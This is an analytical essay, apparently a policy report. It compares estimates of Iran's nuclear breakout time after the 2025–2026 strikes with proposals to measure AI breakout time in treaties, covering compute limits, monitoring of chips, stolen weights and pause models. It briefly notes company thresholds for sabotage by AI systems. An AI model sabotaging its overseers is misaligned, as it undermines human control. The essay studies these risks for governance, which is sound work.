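Before 2021, a sudden fall in breakout time from six months to two would have been more likely if Iran was preparing to break out than if it was not, so it would have raised the odds of a dash. By 2023, the estimate would have been a week or two whether or not Iran was planning one. The ratio of the two likelihoods was therefore close to one, and each new report of a short breakout time barely changed the odds.

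The short breakout time could still matter even when it gave no new information. Albright and colleagues suggest that Iran's leaders might be tempted to build a weapon simply because their engineers could promise one within months, before anyone responded. Roberta Wohlstetter made a similar argument about India. This temptation would make a decision to build a weapon more likely in every month that breakout time stayed short, without indicating which month.

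The number of weapons for which Iran could quickly produce enough highly enriched uranium kept rising. In June 2022 the Institute calculated that Iran could have enough for two weapons within a month of starting. Noronha put the figure at eight in May 2024, and the Institute put it at ten in February 2025. The increase would have mattered to a government that feared a small arsenal more than a single untested bomb. But the figure was no better than breakout time as a guide to intent, since Iran could add to its uranium for years, as it did, without deciding to use any of it.

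## Iran since June 2025: estimates without inspectors

IAEA inspectors visited the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz on 11 June 2025. Israel began bombing two days later, the inspectors stopped work, and they have not entered an Iranian enrichment plant since. Analysts can still choose two of the four inputs to a breakout estimate without inspections, the quantity needed for one weapon and the tails assay. The other two are Iran's uranium stock and its working centrifuges, which inspectors have been unable to count for almost a year and a half.

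### What the strikes destroyed

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that before the attacks, more than 20,000 centrifuges were installed at the three plants then known to be operating.

| Plant | Last inspection | Enrichment level of its product | Damage |
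|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow | 10 June 2025 | Up to 5%, 20% and 60% | Probably very significant |
| Natanz, main plant | 27 May 2025 | Up to 5% | Extensive, with signs of direct hits on the underground halls |
| Natanz, pilot plant | 11 June 2025 | Up to 5% and 60% | Surface part destroyed, underground part extensively damaged |

The IAEA judged the damage from commercial satellite photographs, which cannot show the inside of an underground hall. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) at first thought that the centrifuges were largely intact, according to the Associated Press' *New U.S. intelligence report suggests Iran's nuclear program only set back*. The IAEA's Rafael Grossi thought it "extremely unlikely" that any had survived at the three sites, because centrifuges are delicate and the bombs were so large. Grossi's view is better supported, because the DIA reached its finding within days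 and with low confidence, and later American assessments treated all three plants as destroyed or badly damaged.

Albright's institute went further, concluding that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). But this covers only the plants that outsiders knew about. Iran could have put machines elsewhere during the four years when inspectors had no access to its centrifuge workshops. The strikes also hit several of those workshops, which would slow the production of new centrifuges but not affect any already in storage.

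The attackers could aim only at what they had located. The strikes therefore removed much of the capacity that inspectors had been counting, and most of what remained was capacity the inspectors had never seen or could no longer reach.

### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the bombing began. According to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency calculated the other 8 kg from Iran's declarations and the plants' operating records, so the figure is reliable for that date. The agency says it can give no information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts, though news reports still use the figure in the present tense.

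On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi took this to mean that Iran had moved them. The DIA also thought that Iran had moved at least some of the uranium before the American strikes. Israeli officials believed it was still in place, buried under Isfahan and Fordow. CSIS recounts that American cabinet members gave both accounts within a week.

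The best evidence points to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The IAEA thought that about half of the 60% stock was there. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance that the agency had seen in satellite photographs by early February. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. The traffic might mean that workers were removing uranium, sealing it in or repairing the road, and the agency could not tell which from satellite photographs.

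The other half could be in several places. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) names Fordow, Pickaxe Mountain (a deeply buried site near Natanz), and a tunnel site at Natanz that dates from 2007. President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, and Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reported that a new study had raised alarm about it in September.

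Inspectors could find 90% of the stock and still be unable to rule out a weapon, because less than a tenth of it is enough for one bomb. That amount is about 42 kg, according to The Media Line's *UN Report Says Iran Expanded Nuclear Stockpile Before Israeli Strikes*.

### The plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, Iran told the agency that it "intends to establish" a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began.

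Inspectors have still not seen the enrichment plant. In February 2026 the agency offered to look at the design documents in Tehran instead. Iran replied that the plant had been attacked, but did not say where it was. Diplomats have said they believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), though a senior diplomat said that its whereabouts and status remained unknown.

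If the diplomats are right, Iran may have a place to enrich uranium next to a large part of its 60% stock. But there is no public evidence that the plant ever held a working centrifuge. In its letter, Iran described an intention, while in public that month it announced that it had already built the site and would activate it. An empty hall ready for centrifuges would fit both statements. It would save Iran the time needed to dig and build, but Iran would still have to find the centrifuges, install them and get them running.

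### From a delay of months to nine months or a year

The DIA produced the first estimate after the strikes, on 23 June 2025, and found that they had set Iran's programme back by only a few months. The White House called this "flat-out wrong", and Trump said that the sites were totally destroyed. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission claimed a delay of many years and said the damage could last if Iran did not get access to nuclear material, a condition that CSIS also reports. The Israeli claim therefore depended on Iran not recovering its buried uranium.

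American agencies later estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a weapon, up from three to six months before the strikes. This implied that the strikes had caused a delay of about six months, longer than the few months the DIA had estimated but far shorter than Israel's estimate of many years.

Unlike the figures above, CSIS's post-strike estimates are breakout times. If Iran still had its whole stock of enriched uranium, it would need one to three months, including about six weeks to install nine cascades of IR-6 centrifuges. If it had lost its 20% and 60% uranium, it would need at least 6 to 12 months, because it would have to rebuild more capacity and start from uranium enriched to between 2% and 5%. CSIS called any such estimate highly speculative. Both scenarios assume that Iran had thousands of undeclared centrifuges, so neither applies if it had few or none.

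### Why the second war did not change the estimate

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a truce took effect on 7 April. Two months after the war began, Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reported that the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon had not changed since the previous summer, according to three people familiar with the intelligence.

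They attributed this partly to the choice of targets. American forces had concentrated on conventional weapons, Iran's leaders and its arms industry. Israel hit nuclear sites, but apparently not ones that would matter much in a dash for a bomb. Albright's institute lists the heavy-water plant and the Ardakan plant, which makes uranium ore concentrate, among the sites attacked in the war. Heavy water is useful for making plutonium, and a state with hundreds of kilograms of 60% enriched uranium does not need fresh ore for its first bomb. The IAEA also saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz, but the earlier strikes had already put that plant out of action.

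Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst who led assessments of Iran's programme, was not surprised. He said that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in places too deep for American bombs to reach. In June 2025 the United States attacked Isfahan with cruise missiles instead of its heaviest bombs because it expected the bombs to fail against the site's lower levels. American officials have since considered sending troops into the tunnels to seize the uranium.

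The unchanged figure may mean that analysts have learned nothing new, rather than that nothing has happened. Before June 2025, inspectors reported every quarter on how much uranium Iran had and how many cascades were running, and independent analysts revised their estimates accordingly. Since then, the public inputs to those estimates have been fixed at their values for 13 June 2025. American agencies have other sources, such as satellites, intercepts and informants, and may have good grounds for thinking that Iran has not rebuilt. Outsiders cannot tell how far the unchanged estimate is based on that evidence.

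The war may have affected the danger in ways the breakout estimate leaves out. Marco Rubio and other officials argued that destroying Iran's air defences had made a dash for a bomb less dangerous because Iran could no longer protect its nuclear sites. This argument is about response time, and it is fair if the attackers know where to strike. The opening attacks also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American intelligence agencies believe that his son and successor, Mojtaba, is more interested in acquiring a nuclear weapon than his father was, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*, citing *The New York Times*.

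### How far the missing inputs move the answer

The separative work formula shows how much depends on the two unknowns. Suppose that Iran has a small hidden plant with 175 IR-6 centrifuges, less than 1% of the number the strikes are thought to have knocked out. By Goldston's figures, such a group does 912 SWU a year and would need 25 days if Iran can recover its 60% uranium. If it cannot, its best remaining material is some 6,000 kg of uranium enriched up to 5%. An operator in a hurry could leave 2% in the tails, feed in about 815 kg and finish with 830 SWU of work:

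**830 / 912 = 0.91 years, or 11 months**

Now suppose Iran has no hidden plant and needs six months to build one of the same size. Six months is the low end of CSIS's range for rebuilding capacity, although CSIS was considering a larger plant.

| | 60% uranium recoverable | Only 5% uranium available |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden plant exists | 25 days | 11 months |
| No plant, six months to build one | 7 months | 17 months |

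The longest time is about twenty times the shortest, although all four cases assume the same physics, machines and quantity for a bomb. In June 2020, when inspectors were still visiting, the longest estimate was only twice the shortest. If the four cases are equally likely, the average is nine months, but there is a one in four chance that the time is under a month. The average hides that chance, so it would be a poor basis for planning.

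Digging out the uranium would also take time, but whether this adds to the total depends on whether the plant already exists. If clearing a tunnel took two months, the shortest case would rise from 25 days to nearly three months. The seven-month case would not change, because some workers could dig while others built the plant. Bombing tunnel entrances therefore delays a state most when it already has a hidden plant.

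A bigger plant would shorten the times further. Nine groups of this size would need under three days with the 60% uranium and about five weeks without it. Iran may also have lost access to the 5% uranium, since inspectors have not seen that either. Starting from natural uranium, the small plant would need more than five years.

No public evidence shows which of the four cases is true. Analysts who want a cautious estimate will assume the worst, as they did before the strikes, and choose the first. That worst case now depends on a plant that may not exist, whereas the earlier one was based on cascades that inspectors had counted and production they had measured.

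### Know-how and material

Albright has argued that counting material also leaves out the loss of expertise. He told Reuters that Israel's killing of many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that worked as intended. Knowledge can't be bombed, he said, "but know-how certainly can be destroyed". Designs and test data survive in files, but the practical skill of people who have cast metal, assembled parts and found out what goes wrong is harder to replace.

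North Korea's weak first test and the delays in Iraq's weapons group are good evidence for this. Losing such people should lengthen the time to a weapon but not the breakout time. Nobody has published an estimate of how much delay the killings caused, and Albright spoke of added uncertainty without giving a number of months. The American estimate did not lengthen during the second war, and some experts suspect that Iran is further from a bomb than that estimate suggests.

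The strikes hit the part of the Isfahan uranium conversion plant where Iran produced uranium metal, which it would need for the core of a bomb. Rubio and Vice President JD Vance argued that this loss had removed Iran's path to a weapon, whatever had happened to the stockpile. The loss would add a step, but it is less clear how much it would hinder Iran, because one bomb's worth of uranium is a small amount to convert and a workshop for it would be far easier to hide than the original plant.

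Brewer and Albright can both be right because they are answering different questions. If Iran has recovered its 60% uranium and has a small plant, enrichment takes weeks, and the skill of the surviving scientists largely determines when it gets a bomb. If it has neither, the material determines the date. Brewer's point matters more for a government choosing what to do next, because Iran can train new scientists over several years, while the uranium will be as usable in a decade as it is now, provided its containers hold. Removing the uranium would lengthen every entry in the left-hand column of the table, but another round of assassinations would not lengthen any.

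### The agency's findings in late 2026

Inspectors would normally check a stock of highly enriched uranium every month to meet the IAEA's one-month detection target. By November 2026 they had not seen Iran's stock for seventeen months. They visited most of the undamaged sites after the first war, but since February 2026 they have been only to the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel and has little bearing on a breakout attempt.

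In a report of 1 September, the agency described Iran's "continued refusal to engage" and said it could not verify the status of facilities and material it had been unable to inspect. Eight days later, the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. This was the first such referral in twenty years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). China and Russia voted against it and can veto any council action, so a response was unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The earlier UN sanctions had already returned in 2025.

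Iran's ambassador to the agency said that the bombing had made safe access "materially impossible". In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States replied that the agency itself saw no technical or safety obstacle. Iran's other objection is about security, and it is harder to dismiss because an inspector's record of where the uranium is would be very useful to someone planning to bomb or seize it. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran told the agency in November that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran also worried about leaks, because the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its programme.

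The agency says Iran's legal duty to accept inspections does not depend on whether it feels threatened. But Iran's refusal is weak evidence of a dash for a bomb, because a government secretly enriching uranium would keep inspectors out, and so might one that only wanted to protect its last bargaining chip from another air strike.

In its report of 13 November, the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about being kept away from the Isfahan plant, and that it knew neither the plant's exact location nor whether it held nuclear material. It also called the lack of information about the uranium a serious proliferation concern. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" when the board met on 19 November. Grossi confirmed that the agency had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter.

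The same gap would complicate a new agreement. In October Vance said that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity to end the war, but Murphy (2026) noted in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* that his meaning was unclear. In 2015 negotiators could calculate a one-year breakout time because they knew how many centrifuges and how much uranium Iran had. If inspectors returned, they could weigh whatever uranium Iran showed them and compare it with the 440.9 kg on record, but they have no such record for the centrifuges Iran has made since 2021.

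## Proposals for an AI breakout time in international agreements

Several writers have proposed measuring AI breakout time, which is how long a government or company would need to get from permitted AI systems to prohibited or dangerous ones. Analysts used a similar measure for how close Iran was to having the material for a bomb. If AI breakout time is short, other governments have little chance to notice and respond. No international agreement uses this measure, so the proposals rest on reasoning about how AI development works. AI breakout time is also hard to estimate because nobody has a full count of the equipment, which has been true of Iran as well since June 2025.

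### Rolling back chips, AI systems or both

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people at every strategically important activity. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), defines breakout time as how long a country would take to develop dangerous AI capabilities or carry out particular prohibited activities. A country could therefore have separate breakout times for making its own advanced chips, building a secret data centre and training a system with a given ability. Barnett and Scher ask, for example, how long China or North Korea would need to produce a chip as good as Nvidia's H100, but they offer no estimate.

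They also apply the idea to a world without a treaty, in which rival powers restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any dangerous project. As in the nuclear case, this standoff is stable only if breakout time is longer than detection time and response time combined. States could meet this condition by watching each other more closely, preparing faster means of sabotage, or lengthening the breakout time.

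Countries could lengthen AI breakout time by dismantling data centres, chips and chip factories, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They could also delete their most capable AI systems and return to weaker ones. Barnett and Scher think both may be necessary, because a state whose AI can automate AI research might break out very quickly even with little compute.

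The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal likewise had to limit both Iran's centrifuges and its uranium stock. A trained AI system is like the uranium stock because the work of producing it has already been done. Inspectors could weigh the uranium Iran gave up, but Barnett and Scher acknowledge that verifying the deletion of an AI system looks difficult. They leave open how long an AI breakout time would need to be.

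### A treaty with limits on compute

The institute published a draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the training of new AI systems while leaving existing ones in use. The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. MIRI's *Summary* gives the main limits:

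| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and the coalition monitors it |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Any training | More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Keeping chips together | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
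| Research that would greatly cut the compute needed, or help training escape detection | Set by a technical body | Controlled or prohibited |

The training limit is low. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times as much compute as the draft would allow.

Scher and colleagues do not give a breakout time for these limits, but part of it can be worked out by the same kind of division as for uranium, with training operations in place of separative work and chips in place of centrifuges. Suppose each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed. The largest cluster that escapes monitoring would then reach the prohibited amount in:

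**10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 5 years**

A secret data centre with 10,000 of the same chips would need three days. The draft therefore depends heavily on finding existing chips, using supply records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in existence may make the breakout time too short. A country that openly defied the agreement might reach superintelligence before others could stop it. If the coalition decommissioned the chips and their supply chain instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version so that people could keep using existing AI, and they are optimistic that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

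North Korea's breakout in 2003 is a reason for caution about that choice, because other governments saw it at once and did not stop it. In a later defence of the draft, MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how other countries can deal with a state that pursues dangerous technology. North Korea suffered severe sanctions, and saboteurs repeatedly attacked Iran's programme. But North Korea still built nuclear weapons. If a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, as MIRI believes, then a response that punishes a breakout without preventing it has failed.

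The draft also requires a departing member to give twelve months' notice, during which the coalition would make sure that the member does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months, the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far. Finke wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to rival them and starts building. A longer notice period gives the coalition more protection against a member that leaves to break out, but it makes members slower to react to an outsider.

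### An Iran-style standard of two to three years

A proposal published online in September 2026, shortly before a planned summit between presidents Trump and Xi, takes the JCPOA's one-year standard as its model. It would permit AI only up to a level from which a skilled and well-funded team would need an estimated two to three years or more to build a dangerous system. A dangerous system is defined as one that could improve itself without human help or carry out biological attacks on people.

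Most of the proposed three years is a margin for error. The proposal is meant to ensure at least one year, because institutions react slowly, though it acknowledges that this figure is somewhat arbitrary. If a three-year estimate turned out to be three times too long, a year would still remain. The same error in a one-year estimate would leave only four months, which would be too short. Published estimates of Iran's breakout time under the 2015 limits differed by more than a factor of three, so this margin seems modest for AI.

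By the author's own estimates, the target would already be hard to meet. The leading companies may be only one to two years from AI that fully improves itself. The author would therefore destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Weights are the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model or train it further. Destroying them cannot push a determined developer back further than the best models that are free to download, which the author puts six to eight months behind the leaders. Adding those months gives:

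**12 to 24 months + 6 to 8 months = 18 to 32 months**

Even if companies destroyed every model better than the downloadable ones, the breakout time would therefore be less than three years, and might be less than two. Only limiting chips or research could extend it further.

The author suggests that a pause permitting GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might have about the same breakout time as one permitting a weaker model and twice as many chips. Kemp described the same trade-off between a uranium stock and centrifuges. The AI example is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how many extra chips would make up for a weaker model.

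The supervising authority could also adjust the threshold. Suppose an agreement permits a system called Model 8, and someone leaks a method that makes training 20% more efficient. The authority might then order Model 8 destroyed and lower the limit to Model 7. If a developer released a model above the limit for anyone to download, the authority could not recall the model, but could reduce the number of chips each organisation may hold.

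Holding the breakout time constant and changing the limits is a sensible response to a technology that keeps changing. But it would require companies to destroy valuable products because of an estimate, and their governments would have good reason to contest that estimate. Unlike disputes about Iran's breakout time, a dispute about the effect of a leaked training method could not start from an agreed formula.

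The author concedes that AI differs from uranium in several ways. A large stock of AI chips already exists without good monitoring, and chips and AI models help to produce better AI, while a kilogram of enriched uranium doesn't help to produce the next one faster. AI progress therefore accelerates, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system may take less time than the fifth before it. Enrichment is more like this than the proposal suggests, because its last stages also take the least work. In both cases, a limit just below the dangerous level leaves little time to respond. The important difference is that physicists can calculate how much work remains from any level of uranium enrichment, and nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI.

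The proposal also describes the JCPOA as keeping Iran a year from a bomb, but that year was only the time needed to produce the fissile material, and building the weapon would have taken longer. There is no such extra time with an AI that can already improve itself without human help, though there is some with a system that helps its user make a virus, because the user must still do the laboratory work. A target longer than Iran's one year is therefore reasonable, although this does not show that two or three years is enough.

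### A response window that shrinks during a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) formally models a pause in AI development by two countries, one of which is six months ahead. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures how long the follower would need to catch up if it secretly resumed development while the leader stayed paused. This catch-up time is similar to a breakout time, but its endpoint is the leader's level of AI development, so the model doesn't require agreement on the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

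The follower makes progress in two ways:

**follower's progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)**

The follower's own research speeds up as it gains compute and better AI. It also benefits from diffusion, the knowledge that spreads from the leading country. In Gan's baseline, diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own slower research, so it needs twelve months to close a six-month lead.

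A simplified version, in which the follower's own research advances at a constant speed a and the initial gap is G, gives:

**catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ**

If diffusion initially contributes 3.9 times as much progress as the follower's own research, the follower takes twice as long as the lead to catch up. A follower that relied entirely on its own research at a constant speed would take only as long as the lead, which is six months here.

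The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The window shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. The follower stays just as far behind during the pause, but a secret programme that starts later has more compute.

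| Months of compliant pause | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

Inspectors who need ten months to discover a secret programme would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. An agreement with a fixed detection deadline would stop working even if no one violated it. The JCPOA prevented a similar decline for its first ten years by limiting Iran's centrifuges, but an AI agreement that let its members keep buying chips would lack that protection.

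### How Gan gets to month 18.9

The second part of Gan's model asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each receives a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond. A shorter response window requires inspectors to find a secret programme sooner. The monitoring needed to make cheating unattractive, expressed as the expected number of findings a month, is:

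**ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / window = 0.383 / window**

In Gan's model, each country gains 1.5 more from mutual restraint than from a race. Monitoring costs 27 per unit, so neither country would pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month, which is roughly a one in eighteen chance each month of exposing a secret programme. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout is 0.383 divided by the catch-up time in months. It reaches the most they would pay for when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, deterring a breakout would cost more than cooperation is worth.

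Most of these inputs are assumptions. The lag and the initial catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan chose how fast compute grows. The diffusion share follows from those choices rather than from measurement. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. Gan also fixes the leader's own opportunity to break out at twelve months. The six-month lag is plausible, since Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. The general result, that growing compute shortens the window, is much better supported than the date.

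The date moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
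| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Never |

In the last case the follower catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Such an agreement could begin if monitoring cost half as much, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. The baseline follower is a weak competitor, whose own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, so an agreement between the United States and a stronger China would not last as long as the baseline suggests. Gan wrote with a proposed five-year pause in mind, which is more than three times as long as the baseline allows.

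The condition for cooperation also requires less monitoring than a government might want. Inspectors have only a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time if there is just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable. To raise that chance to 90% at the start of the pause, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times the most they would accept.

However, overtaking a paused leader may not be decisive. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, a follower that cheats from the start gets ahead, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first. The breakout is dangerous only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could exploit it before its rival recovered. Gan also tests the much higher risks of the original scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader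 would then rather stay paused than respond to a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart is not credible at first. Cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### Whether chips can play the part of fissile material

All of these proposals except Gan's assume that an authority can control chips roughly as inspectors control nuclear material. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that chips are in some ways easier to control. Each of the restricted goods used in civilian and military nuclear work has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, but many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. Training a leading model also requires a large, visible facility, as enrichment does. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT, under which members would export large quantities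 of the best chips only to countries whose AI safeguards satisfied an international agency.

Belfield notes that chips also lose value faster than uranium, because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within a few years. Cutting off a state's supply would therefore gradually weaken it even if it had already built up a stock.

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz take the opposite view in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI has no input that governments can withhold as effectively as plutonium or enriched uranium. Export controls on chips have not prevented reported large-scale smuggling to China, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make the chips themselves. Belfield had judged the smuggling to be relatively small in 2024. The concentration of manufacturers is good evidence that governments could track new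 chips, but much weaker evidence that they could track chips that dealers have already sold or smuggled.

Kahn and Horowitz accept that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up. Breakout time measures this kind of period. Their argument is therefore stronger against a permanent ban on the spread of AI than against a temporary pause, as long as the pause comes with a credible plan for what to do before the time runs out.

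Counting chips is also not enough, because inspectors need to know what the chips are computing. Nuclear agreements can allow power reactors while forbidding bomb-grade uranium and plutonium separation, because a reactor can generate electricity without either. AI has no comparable line between civil and military work (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The same data centre can serve customers and train a prohibited model on the same day.

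Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could not verify rules on such computations today, but think a few years of serious work on special hardware and jointly inspected data centres could make it possible. This conclusion is fairly robust because it already allows for rapid progress in algorithms and for developers spreading training across many small sites. But it covers sites where states cooperate with inspectors. Intelligence agencies would still have to find secret data centres, as they do secret enrichment plants.

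### Better algorithms, AI researchers and copied weights

Even a perfect count of chips would become less informative each year. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given level of AI has been falling by a factor of three a year because researchers find better training methods, as if the uranium needed for a bomb fell by two-thirds every year. A single discovery can cause a larger drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Finke points out that a limit on training compute would therefore slow AI development without pausing it.

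The institute also proposes restricting the research. It estimates in its draft treaty that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them, pay them to work on something else and protect whistleblowers. MIRI adds that a rogue state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That is plausible if people do the research, but less so if the state has AI systems that can do much of it. How well current systems do AI research is an empirical question.

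In Gan's model, capability ranges from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Research at the top of that range goes ten times as fast as at the bottom with the same compute. At full speed, the first half of the range takes fifteen months and the second half takes three. A pause at the midpoint would therefore leave a breakout time of about three months, rather than the nine months that steady progress would imply. These figures depend on the assumed speed-up, but any substantial speed-up would have a similar effect. Supporters of a pause can answer that governments should stop earlier, and the draft treaty aims to halt progress before AI can automate research. The September 2026 proposal expresses doubt that much time remains to do so, because its author expects GPT-6 to accelerate AI research drastically.

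Weights create a different problem because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Iran had less uranium after shipping some abroad, but deleting a model does not affect a stolen copy. Defenders of the analogy reply that the weights of the best models are on a few companies' servers, and that customers only send requests to them. This makes control easier while it lasts. However, Barnett and Scher judged in 2025 that security at AI companies fell far short of what would keep out a hostile government. A cautious estimate would therefore have to be based on the best model a rival could steal, rather than the best it has built. In Gan's model, a follower that stole the leader's weights would close the gap at once, reducing the response window to zero.

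### No agreed end point

Critics dispute the IAEA's significant quantity, but everyone agrees that a bomb needs some minimum number of kilograms of fissile material. For AI, Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. The next table shows how much this uncertainty matters, assuming a secret data centre with 10,000 H100s working at the same speed as before. The last column applies two years of better algorithms at the historical rate.

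| Training that would produce a dangerous system, with today's methods | Time needed now | Time needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 8 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 9.5 months | 1 month |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 11 months |

These times cover only the final training run, not building the data centre, experiments or failed attempts. Even so, they range from days to years for the same chips because one number is unknown. By comparison, using the Wisconsin Project's quantity instead of the IAEA's shortened the uranium estimate by only slightly more than a quarter.

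There may be no single right number for an AI breakout time. The AI Frontiers article argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even a crude weapon transforms its position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The article concedes that superintelligence, which is the institute's main concern, might be an exception.

Negotiators could avoid the problem by choosing a legal limit, such as the draft treaty's 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors could then say clearly whether someone had crossed it, but the time needed to cross it would not show how close anyone was to a dangerous system. The draft tries to tie its limits to danger by letting its technical body test new models and revise the limits. Belfield explains that governments have nevertheless relied on compute because they often learn what a system can do only after a developer has trained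 it. If a test then shows that the system is dangerous, its developer's breakout time is already zero.

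## AI companies' capability thresholds compared with breakout time

Leading AI companies try to identify dangerous abilities before they build systems that have them. They name these abilities in published safety frameworks and test new models for them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. The main text of Anthropic's current framework does not mention nuclear breakout, and neither do the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025. The comparison with breakout time is therefore structural, since in both cases someone chooses a dangerous end point and hopes to act before anyone reaches it.

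### How the companies set thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research. Anthropic would consider the research threshold met in either of two cases:

1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of being competitive.
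2. AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

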